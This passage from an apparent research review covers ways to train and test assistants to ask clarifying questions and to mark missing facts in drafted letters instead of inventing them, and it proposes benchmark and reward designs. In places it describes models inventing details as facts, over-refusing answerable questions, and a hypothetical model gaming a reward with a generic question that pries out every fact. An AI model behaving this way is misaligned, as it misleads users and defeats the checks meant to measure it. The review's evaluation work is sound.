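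## Removing known details from image requests: a training method tested with people

DialogGRPO learned to ask questions by training with simulated users, who never lose patience. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, an October 2026 study by Pranav M R, Cherep, Maes and Singh, also trained a model with simulated users, but tested it with 76 people. The participants had to get an image generator to reproduce a photograph, so the results are only indirect evidence about letters. The training method may transfer to letters more easily, because it needs only a supply of complete descriptions.

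### Building requests with known gaps

The researchers started with 2,000 detailed descriptions of photographs, written by people. A language model split each description into single details. It gave each detail an importance weight from 0 to 1, based on how much the image would change if the detail were different, and wrote a yes-or-no question to check whether a text contains the detail. The researchers kept the 479 descriptions with at least 20 details.

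A program then picked between 1 and 15 details to remove from each description, with important ones more likely to be picked, and a model rewrote the rest as an ordinary request of one to three sentences. For a photograph of a yellow road sign, the request kept 14 details, such as the sign's diamond shape, and left out eight, including the black horse and buggy pictured on it.

The assistant receives only the request and asks one question at a time. The simulated user has the full description but is told to answer only the question asked, giving one detail at a time. If the description doesn't contain the answer, the user expresses no preference. When the questions end, the assistant writes the final description for the image generator.

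Some simulated users answer every question. Others lose patience after a random number of answers, *p*:

*probability that p is at most b = (b ÷ B)^1.5*

where *B* is the most questions the assistant may ask. If *B* is 8, for example, the user gives up after four answers or fewer about 35% of the time.

### The reward

The reward is the weighted share of the removed details that the assistant recovers:

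*reward = total weight of removed details in the final description ÷ total weight of all removed details*

Suppose the request about the road sign had lost only these four details:

| Removed detail | Weight | In the final description? |
|---|---|---|
| The sign shows a black horse and buggy | 0.9 | Yes |
| The horse and buggy face right | 0.7 | No |
| The sky is blue | 0.7 | Yes |
| There is a tree | 0.5 | No |

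The reward would be (0.9 + 0.7) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.5), or 0.57. If all four details counted equally, it would be 0.5. The researchers used equal weights for training because they are simpler, and both versions ranked the 15 test conditions in the same order.

The assistant can't sensibly ask which way the horse faces until it knows there is a horse. Because the reward comes at the end of the conversation, a question also earns credit for the later questions it makes possible.

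However, the reward doesn't penalise wrong details. The assistant's instructions tell it to "fill in the most likely choice" for anything visually important that the user never specified. This is reasonable for a picture, which can't leave the colour of the sky blank. In a letter, the same reward would favour invented dates over placeholders, as Zhang, Knox and Choi's exact-match score would.

### Training and simulated results

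The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that VagueBench also covers. In each round of training, the model held 32 conversations about each of eight requests, and training favoured the conversations that scored above the average for the same request. If the model could guess the blue sky from the request alone, most of the 32 descriptions would include it, so including it would give a conversation little or no advantage. This method compares whole conversations, unlike DialogGRPO, which compares individual questions.

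One version of the model trained with patient users and another with impatient ones. The researchers tested both on 78 new descriptions with three question budgets: no questions, one question per removed detail, or as many as the assistant chose, up to twice the number of removed details. The table shows the share of removed details that appeared in the final description. Its figures are rounded and calculated from the differences the researchers report.

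| Budget and simulated user | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per detail, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| One question per detail, impatient user | about 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Assistant chooses, patient user | about 12% | about 70% | about 63% |
| Assistant chooses, impatient user | about 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

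The first row is the best evidence that training improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. Without questions, the model trained with patient users did no better than the untrained one. When the models could ask a patient user one question per detail, asking added 13 percentage points for the untrained model and 65 for the trained one. Training with impatient users improved guessing by only 3.4 points, compared with a gain of 49 points when the model could ask.

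Part of the improvement came from asking broader questions. With one question per detail, the trained models' questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's. The researchers had another model check 667 answers to the model trained with patient users, and 31% gave two or more removed details, although the simulated user had been told to give one at a time. Most of these details were on a topic named in the question, and the simulated user volunteered only 1% of them. The researchers conclude that the model wasn't simply exploiting the simulated user, which seems fair. But a model that gets two details from one answer isn't necessarily better at working out which detail matters most.

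When the assistant chose how much to ask, training improved recovery by 45 to 58 points. After the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final description, the advantage was only 6 to 17 points. This adjustment is probably too strict, since a good question often gets a longer answer.

When the trained models could choose when to stop asking questions, they recovered 7 to 13 points less than when they had to ask one question per removed detail. One likely reason is that they had no such choice during training, so the reward never depended on when they stopped. Training with impatient users didn't help the model deal with them. The model trained with patient users recovered slightly more in both tests.

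### The test with people

The researchers preregistered the study with people, recording their plan in advance. They later loosened one exclusion rule, which affected three participants. Each of the 76 people completed six rounds, three with the untrained model and three with the one trained with patient users, making 456 sessions in total.

In each round, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt for it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The generator then made one image, which the participant couldn't revise. The researchers offered a bonus for images that closely matched the photograph.

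A model computes the similarity scores by turning texts and images into lists of numbers and comparing them, with 1 as the highest score. Each figure in the table is the change in similarity from the participant's own prompt, or the image it would have produced, to the final version.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
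| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Change in similarity, final image to photograph | +0.0085 | +0.0160 |
| Change in similarity, final text to full description | +0.0177 | +0.0350 |
| Change in similarity, final text to photograph | −0.020 | −0.010 |

People got closer matches with the trained model while answering about two fewer questions. The advantage was clearest when they answered three to five questions, and there was no clear advantage when they answered none or one. This is again what we would expect if the questions caused the improvement.

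The trained model saved time only because people answered fewer questions. For the same number of questions, the two models took about equally long. People also read and wrote 37% more words with the trained model, because the questions and answers were longer. With both models, the final text was less similar to the photograph than the participant's own prompt was. The researchers suggest that text length may affect this measure, which is plausible, since the images themselves improved.

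The improvement in the images was also small. Which model a person used explained less than 1% of the variation in how much their image improved. Training raised the same measure by about 0.05 in simulation, but by 0.0075 with people. One likely reason is that people had the photograph in front of them and typically wrote 74 words before the first question, so fewer details were left to recover. Nobody rated the images, so it isn't clear whether people would notice the difference.

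The researchers suspect that people stopped sooner with the trained model because they felt they had communicated enough. People may also have found the longer questions more tiring, and the study can't tell these explanations apart.

### Which missing information matters most

The photograph stayed on the screen, so participants could answer almost any question about it by looking. Someone reporting a software fault may not know the answers to an agent's questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions are worth asking when that is the case. They removed different kinds of information from real bug reports and measured how often an agent could still fix the fault. Across 700 shortened reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

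They then used Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one item across different combinations of the others, to estimate how much each kind of information contributed. Details of the error, such as the error message, accounted for 34% of the total. Details of how to implement the fix accounted for 18%, and the behaviour the user expected for 11%. The margins of error overlap, so this order is only suggestive.

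Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information people omit most often isn't the information that matters most. In their text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of unclear reports and error information from 33%, but their table reverses these figures. If the table is right, people most often omit error information, which is what the agent needs most.

This experiment, like *LHAW*'s test, would be hard to run on letters, but a housing adviser could probably say which facts decide a repairs case.

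### Which questions users can answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied what makes a question answerable by having GPT-5 and a smaller version, GPT-5 Nano, ask about shortened reports. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or do, such as "Which Python version?" A question like "What is the optimal version?" asks for a judgement the user may be unable to make.

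For the boiler letter, the equivalent question would be "Do you have a text or email in which you told him?" The tenant can check this in a minute. "When did your landlord contact a plumber?" may be just as relevant, but only the landlord may know the answer.

They then trained a Qwen3-8B model with a reward for asking relevant, answerable questions and tested it on 250 shortened reports, with GPT-5 simulating the user.

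| Who asks the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| Trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Trained model, without the reward for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| Trained model, without the reward for relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

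The trained model was about as successful as GPT-5, fixing only three more faults, but it asked 41% fewer questions. A larger share of its questions were about the error itself (26%, compared with 10% for GPT-5). It still asked about three questions per report, and only about one of them was answerable.

Without the reward for answerability, asking was hardly better than not asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its instructions with useless material. That may partly explain the result, but GPT-5 Nano's questions were no more answerable, yet the agent fixed noticeably more faults with them. Leaving out the reward must also have changed something else about the questions.

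No real users took part, and the full report is only a rough guide to what a user knows. Someone who left the software version out of their report could probably still look it up, but a question about it would count as unanswerable in the study.

### Why more questions can stop helping

In the same study, success levelled off as the number of questions rose, while the share of answerable questions fell. After the obvious gaps are covered, further questions are more likely to be about things the user doesn't know or that don't affect the result.

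*Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in web search. The study removed details from 518 search requests and let seven models ask up to three questions each. The simulated user replied "unknown" unless the original request contained the answer. When a model could ask only one question, it got this reply 60–70% of the time. Questions about location got it most often, 75–87% of the time, although they sound sensible for almost any search.

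A second question improved every model's average search results, but a third didn't always help. GPT-5.2 scored 26.5 out of 100 with one question, 27.1 with two and 26.3 with three, compared with 19.4 for searches without questions. ERNIE-4.5-Turbo kept improving and had the highest score with three questions, 28.3. So extra questions can still help if they cover something new.

Huang and colleagues also required the model that rewrote the search to leave a detail open when the user didn't know it, and the model almost never added a year or a place of its own. An assistant writing a letter needs the same rule. If the tenant replies, "I can't remember when I told him", the assistant should word the letter so that it doesn't need the date.

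### Using finished letters in place of image descriptions

A developer could build training requests from finished letters in much the same way. A model would split a tenant's repairs letter into details, remove some of them, such as the date of the first report, and rewrite the rest as a short message. A simulated tenant with the full letter would then answer the assistant's questions, so the developer would not need to collect conversations. To protect privacy, the developer could replace real names and dates with fictional ones rather than delete them, because the assistant needs to learn to ask about those details.

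However, a finished letter doesn't contain everything its writer knew. Suppose a tenant forgot to mention that a baby lives in the flat. If the assistant asked about children, the simulated tenant couldn't answer, and training would count a useful question as wasted. Letters that an experienced adviser had checked would have fewer gaps like this.

The program would also need to remove the kinds of detail that people leave out. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that people often omit what seems obvious to them, whereas their program chose details at random, favoring important ones. The importance weights would have to change too, because a date matters far more than its length of a word or two would suggest.

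The biggest difference is how easily the user can spot a mistake. Someone who wanted a horse and buggy on a sign can see at once that the image doesn't have one, but a wrong date in a letter is much easier to miss. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, 21 people each reviewed one recommendation that broke a requirement shown on the screen and one that contradicted its source. Six identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the factual error.

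Recovering most of the missing details is therefore less useful in a letter than in an image. If a letter lacked five facts and the assistant had a 78% chance of recovering each one, about the best rate in the simulated tests, 71% of letters would still lack at least one. The assistant would have to leave a placeholder for each missing fact or write around it.

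## Testing and training invention, placeholders and questions together

Even an assistant that asks good questions will sometimes have to write a letter with facts still missing, so a test needs to measure both its questions and its writing. Few published tests measure both. Takano counted invented details in résumés but had no applicant who could answer questions, while VagueBench measured questions but treated a letter with a placeholder as a failure.

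### The closest published tests

The nearest thing to a comparison of all the options comes from Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*. They gave 86 everyday tasks to 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and ran each task three times with a simulated user. Another model then labelled how the assistant responded to the first missing fact that could change the result:

- It asked and waited for the reply.
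- It went ahead and asked at the same time.
- It went ahead without asking, but pointed out its assumptions, placeholders or uncertainty.
- It went ahead and treated a guess as an established fact.
- It left out whatever depended on the fact, without explaining why.

Qwen's and Google's models often presented guesses as facts, while the larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions. A developer can't find out which a model does by asking it, because when Song and colleagues had models describe their own habits, the answers matched the models' most common behaviour only about half the time.

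These labels cover nearly every way of handling the boiler letter, but they group placeholders with stated assumptions. The difference matters because when the tenant copies the letter, a placeholder stays in the text and a note about an assumption doesn't. The judge also labels only the first gap, so a letter that leaves a blank for the date and then invents a phone call would look careful. Song and colleagues didn't count unsupported claims.

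In a much smaller test that is closer to the boiler letter, *In With the Old*, Lauritsen and Westermann (2026) gave GPT-4o a list of what a tenant's letter to a landlord should contain, along with five flawed drafts. Most of the drafts lacked relevant facts, such as the date the tenant contacted the landlord. The model asked questions, the researchers answered them, and the model rewrote the letter. Its questions covered every gap in all five cases, and none of the finished letters contained an invented fact.

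Five letters are too few to show that the model rarely invents facts. A model that invented something in 45% of letters would still write five clean ones about 5% of the time. The researchers also answered every question, so the test can't show what the model would have written without a reply. The model had instructions to ask only about the listed requirements, but it usually asked about other things too, such as whether the landlord had responded. That question could improve the letter, but in two cases the model asked the user to correct their text or confirm a spelling, which it could have handled itself.

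Whether a model leaves a blank also depends on whether the format allows one. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models a social media post that showed the number of replies but not their text, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in a required field for the public's mood. When the field also allowed "insufficient evidence", it never invented one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a reaction 90% of the time even with that option, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form.

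These were data forms, but a letter template with a required date field would put a model in the same position. A prompt that bans placeholders, like the one Chen and colleagues used for personal statements, would do the same. A drafting test should therefore allow blanks. A second version could forbid them, to measure how much the format matters.

### How scoring can reward invention

A test with a bad scoring rule can encourage the behaviour it is meant to detect. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rate "I don't know"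 below an answer with errors.

They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, *t*, and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect

*score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)*

which is above 0 only if *p* is greater than *t*.

One possible value for *t* comes from the boiler letter, where guessing the date was better than asking only if the guess was more than 95% likely to be right. With *t* at 0.95, a wrong answer loses 19 points. A guess among thirty equally likely dates would average +0.03 points under ordinary scoring and −18.3 under this rule. A placeholder, treated as "I don't know", would score 0 under both.

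The arithmetic is hard to dispute. Kalai and colleagues also argue that these benchmarks shape what developers train for, but they don't measure how much. They set aside errors that a grader can't judge from the prompt and reply alone, which would include a date invented for a tenant. So a drafting test has to give the grader the facts that the assistant didn't have. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

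Among recent models, the choice of scoring rule can change which one comes first. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers (68%). But the test's main index also penalises wrong answers, while declining to answer carries no penalty. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on that index with 54, and Fable 5.1 is third with 46. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 got 22% wrong and Gemini 4 Carbon at most 12%, since Gemini isn't among the three most accurate entries. A user who can easily check the answers might prefer Fable 5.1, and one who can't might prefer Gemini.

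### What tests of unanswerable questions add

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a dog owner asks how much medicine to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model could pass by asking for clarification, expressing uncertainty, declining, or pointing out which part it couldn't answer.

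For some maths and science questions, the researchers deleted everything before the final question and also kept the original version. This design is useful for testing drafting because it shows whether a model responds to the missing information or treats every request the same way.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, and often made up the missing details. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts that their final answers left out. These models are now old, but Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same weakness in newer ones. People were better at recognising unanswerable questions than any of the seven reasoning models they were compared with.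 Those seven were fairly small models with downloadable weights, so the result may not hold for the largest current models.

A test that only counted abstentions would give full marks to a model that never answered. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by damaging source texts with 176 methods, including removing a critical fact, at three levels of severity. At the lowest level, a competent model should still be able to answer.

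GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that made fewer mistakes of one kind tended to make more of the other (a correlation of −0.78). The best model refused for the right reason 73.0% of the time when it had one document and 47.4% when it had several.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) shows the same trade-off within single answers. It used questions that the supplied material only partly covered, and scored the covered and uncovered parts separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the uncovered parts. Adding one sentence that told it to stay within the material reduced this to zero. With the same sentence, a small Llama model's rate fell from 90% to 6%, but the model also withheld information on 7% of the covered parts. In a letter, this would be like leaving a blank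 for a date the tenant had given.

### A combined test for drafting

A developer could combine these parts into a test for letters. None of the studies above used the whole design, so it remains a proposal.

1. Write a complete fact sheet about a fictional person, much like Takano's claim sheets, and have an expert mark which facts the letter needs.
2. Write four requests from each sheet. One includes every fact. Another omits a detail that the letter can do without, such as which room the boiler is in. The other two omit one necessary fact and three necessary facts.
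3. Send each request twice. One simulated user has the full sheet and answers questions. The other can't reply, so the assistant's first response is final.
4. Compare each finished letter with the facts the user supplied and the facts the developer removed.

*A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) already builds requests this way for business data. For example, it takes a full question about stock levels and removes the product, the site or the date. The version missing only one fact matters because *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models are worse at detecting omissions when there are fewer of them.

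With 100 fact sheets, each assistant would write up to 800 letters. If it invented something in 10% of one group of 100 letters, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

*AbsenceBench* also found that models detect missing text much better when a placeholder marks the gap. A model acting as judge could therefore miss the same omissions as the assistant, so it should work through a list of the removed facts one by one. A date the tenant never gave is an invention even if it matches the fact sheet.

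For less clear-cut claims, developers could check the judge the way Guo and Wolfe checked their rubrics, by writing sample replies, having people label them compliant or not, and comparing those labels with the scores. The check is worth doing because the judge in *AbstentionBench* was right 88% of the time and the one in *AgentHabit* agreed with people 84% of the time. Errors of that size could easily hide the difference between an assistant that invents facts in 5% of letters and one that does so in 8%.

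The test would report six measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Problem it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims per draft | Details about the user that neither the request nor a reply supports | Invention |
| Missing facts flagged | Share of the missing necessary facts that the assistant marks with a placeholder or asks about | Gaps the user won't notice |
| Needless placeholders | Placeholders for facts the user supplied | Excess brackets |
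| Supplied facts retained | Share of the necessary facts supplied that appear correctly in the letter | Vague text |
| Questions per draft | Number of questions, reported separately for complete and incomplete requests | Over-asking |
| User's time | Minutes spent replying, filling in blanks and correcting mistakes | A poor balance between the other problems |

Stated assumptions and drafts that write around a missing fact need separate scoring rules. An assumed date should count as an unsupported claim, but the results should also record that the assistant disclosed the assumption. If the assistant writes around the date, it invents nothing, but the tenant may never realise that a date would help. A note such as "I left out when you first reported this" could reasonably count as flagging the gap.

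### How the ranking depends on the user

Suppose a letter needs six facts and the tenant has supplied four. Three imaginary assistants each follow one fixed habit, even when no facts are missing.

| | Always invents | Always leaves two placeholders | Always asks two questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing facts flagged | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Supplied facts retained if the tenant can reply | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
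| Supplied facts retained if the tenant can't reply | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | No letter |
| Needless placeholders in a complete request | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Questions about a complete request | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The two careful assistants look equally good unless the tenant can't reply or has already given all the needed facts. In those cases, each fails in a way that checking for unsupported claims won't detect.

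The tenant's time depends on two more numbers. Let *E* be the minutes it takes to sort out a mistake after the letter has gone, and *R* the minutes lost by answering both questions, including any wait. As in the earlier example, suppose that 70% of invented details are wrong, a placeholder takes half a minute to fill in, and the tenant overlooks 5% of placeholders. The expected times are

*inventing = 2 × 0.7 × E = 1.4E*

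*placeholders = 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.05 × E = 1 + 0.1E*

*asking = R*

| Situation | *E* | *R* | Inventing | Placeholders | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A casual note, where mistakes are easy to fix | 0.5 | 2 | **0.7** | 1.05 | 2 |
| The boiler letter, with the tenant at the keyboard | 20 | 2 | 28 | 3 | **2** |
| The boiler letter, with the tenant busy elsewhere | 20 | 10 | 28 | **3** | 10 |
| A court document, with the tenant busy elsewhere | 120 | 10 | 168 | 13 | **10** |

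Each assistant is the fastest in at least one situation. Inventing is faster than leaving placeholders only if a mistake takes less than about 46 seconds to fix. This calculation leaves out the recipient, who may object to a false statement even if it took none of the sender's time. Asking is faster than leaving placeholders if *R* is less than 1 + 0.1*E*, so a long wait can be worthwhile when mistakes are serious enough.

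A single overall score would hide all this, so the test should report the measures separately and give the values of *E* and *R* behind any ranking. Kalai and colleagues' idea of stating the threshold in the prompt would also work here. If the tenant adds "I'm going out, so I can't answer questions", an adaptable assistant should switch from asking questions to leaving placeholders. It could then match the best time in both versions of the boiler letter, which none of the three imaginary assistants can do.

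An assistant can also combine placeholders with questions. *FilingLoop* (2026), a system for revising company disclosures, makes every change that the evidence supports and asks for the facts it still needs. The next round starts from the updated draft and covers only the unresolved points. If an assistant wrote a tenant's letter this way, the tenant would have most of the letter even without answering the questions.

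### Example drafts

The simplest way to teach a model to leave placeholders is to train it on incomplete requests paired with letters that contain them. Ordinary training data may include very few such pairs. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model, after each stage of its training. Learning from examples made it better at abstaining from most kinds of unanswerable question, but much worse at abstaining when the question lacked necessary context. They suspect the training data contained too few examples of this last kind.

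Whoever writes the example letters should have only what the user typed, to avoid the problem that gave STaR-GATE's Zara an imaginary snake.

The model's likely shortcut is to use too many placeholders. If every training letter has a blank for the date, the model may leave one even when the tenant has given the date. Counting needless placeholders would reveal this, and adding the same requests with their dates restored should help prevent it. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a similar mixture for training, with about 60% unanswerable questions and 40% answerable.

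Copying a more careful model may not be enough. Song and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B on complete conversations by Claude Opus 5, the model whose habits differed most from Gemma's. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, Gemma's similarity to Opus went from 0.604 to 0.601. This figure is an average over 23 habits, so Gemma could have improved at handling missing facts without the average rising. But the result suggests that whole conversations are an inefficient way to teach one habit, probably because they differ in so many other ways.

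Prompts may not work either. When Song and colleagues told the same model to adopt its rarest way of handling missing information, it did so 1.6% of the time, no more often than before. An instruction to use lots of decorative symbols worked 96.5% of the time.

### Preference pairs that differ only at the gap

Developers can use preference data to target missing facts more precisely. They can take one letter, change only the sentence that needs the missing fact, and reverse which version is preferred when the tenant supplies the fact.

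| What the tenant typed | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No date | "I first reported this fault on [date]." | "I first reported this fault on 3 November." |
| "I told him on 3 November" | "I first reported this fault on 3 November." | "I first reported this fault on [date]." |
| "I told him on 3 November" | "I first reported this fault on 3 November." | "I have already reported this fault." |
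| No date, and no time for questions | A letter with "[date]" | A question and no letter |

Where both versions are letters, the rest of the text is the same, so the model can't learn to prefer a warmer or longer letter instead. The mathematics of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs, shows why this helps. DPO increases the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts, compared with the model's starting point. A text's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, and the words before the date are identical in both letters, so they cancel out:

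*difference = log p("[date]" | text so far) − log p("3 November" | text so far) + difference in later words*

The later words nearly cancel too, because the two letters continue the same way. Almost all of the training therefore affects the choice between a blank and a date.

*RefusalBench* gives some reason for optimism about preference training. At every size, versions of the open model OLMo 2 trained with DPO refused more accurately than versions trained only on examples, and at one size they were 3.4 times as accurate. Accuracy started low, though, and the largest DPO version was still right only 19.3% of the time. None of these studies used pairs that differed only in a placeholder, so how well such pairs would work is unknown.

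Pairs can also teach a model when to ask. If someone wants to write to a friend after twenty years of silence but doesn't explain the quarrel, the pair should favour a question over a letter full of blanks. A model trained only on pairs like this could learn to ask every time, so each one needs a counterpart in which the user has explained the quarrel and the letter is preferred. Counting how often the model still asks when a request is complete would show whether it had learned the difference.

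### Rewards checked against the fact list

In reinforcement learning, developers can compute the reward directly from the fact list. The reward should include the share of supplied facts that the letter keeps, as well as a penalty for unsupported claims. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by writing "There is a problem in my flat. Please fix it." This letter invents nothing, but it leaves out most of what the tenant supplied.

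One possible reward, with weights chosen only for illustration, is

*reward = facts used correctly + 0.5 × missing facts marked by a placeholder − 2 × unsupported claims − needless placeholders − 0.25 × questions*

Facts from the tenant's replies also count as facts used. For the letter that needs six facts, four of them supplied, the scores would be:

| What the assistant does | Calculation | Reward |
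|---|---|---|
| Uses the four facts and invents two | 4 − 2 × 2 | 0 |
| Writes a vague letter with one of the facts | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves placeholders for all six facts | 0.5 × 2 − 4 | −3 |
| Uses the four facts and leaves two placeholders | 4 + 0.5 × 2 | 5 |
| Asks two questions and uses the answers | 6 − 0.25 × 2 | 5.5 |
| Asks six questions, four of them unnecessary, and uses the answers | 6 − 0.25 × 6 | 4.5 |
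| Asks two questions, gets no reply and writes nothing | −0.25 × 2 | −0.5 |

Training should include users who can't reply as well as users who can. Otherwise asking first would always beat leaving placeholders, and the model wouldn't learn when to use placeholders.

Research on questions with definite answers suggests that similar rewards can work. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded small models for correct results and penalised them for continuing to reason after they had worked out whether anything was missing. Correct abstention rose by 14.7% on average, and the models could still answer complete questions. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) also trains models to stop when a maths problem lacks a necessary premise, and requires "insufficient information" as the whole answer. That answer is reasonable for a maths problem, but a tenant still needs the rest of the letter. Scoring each fact separately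 gives credit for the parts the assistant can write.

A model could still exploit the reward by learning to begin every conversation with "Please tell me everything about the problem", which counts as one question and might get a simulated user to reveal every fact on the sheet. *Asking What Matters* observes that generic questions are easy to answer but give people little guidance about what to include. A real tenant might write three paragraphs and still forget the date. The simulated user should therefore reveal only what the assistant specifically asks about, and the test should include an estimate of the time people would spend typing. A small trial with real users would show whether that estimate was realistic.

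Finally, the judge that scores the finished model should be a different model from those that wrote the letters or supplied the reward. Muhamed and colleagues had models check test questions, and the models approved 91% of the questions they had written themselves and 82% of those written by other models. Testing with new fact sheets would also help, because the finished model may have learned which facts the training sheets usually left out.
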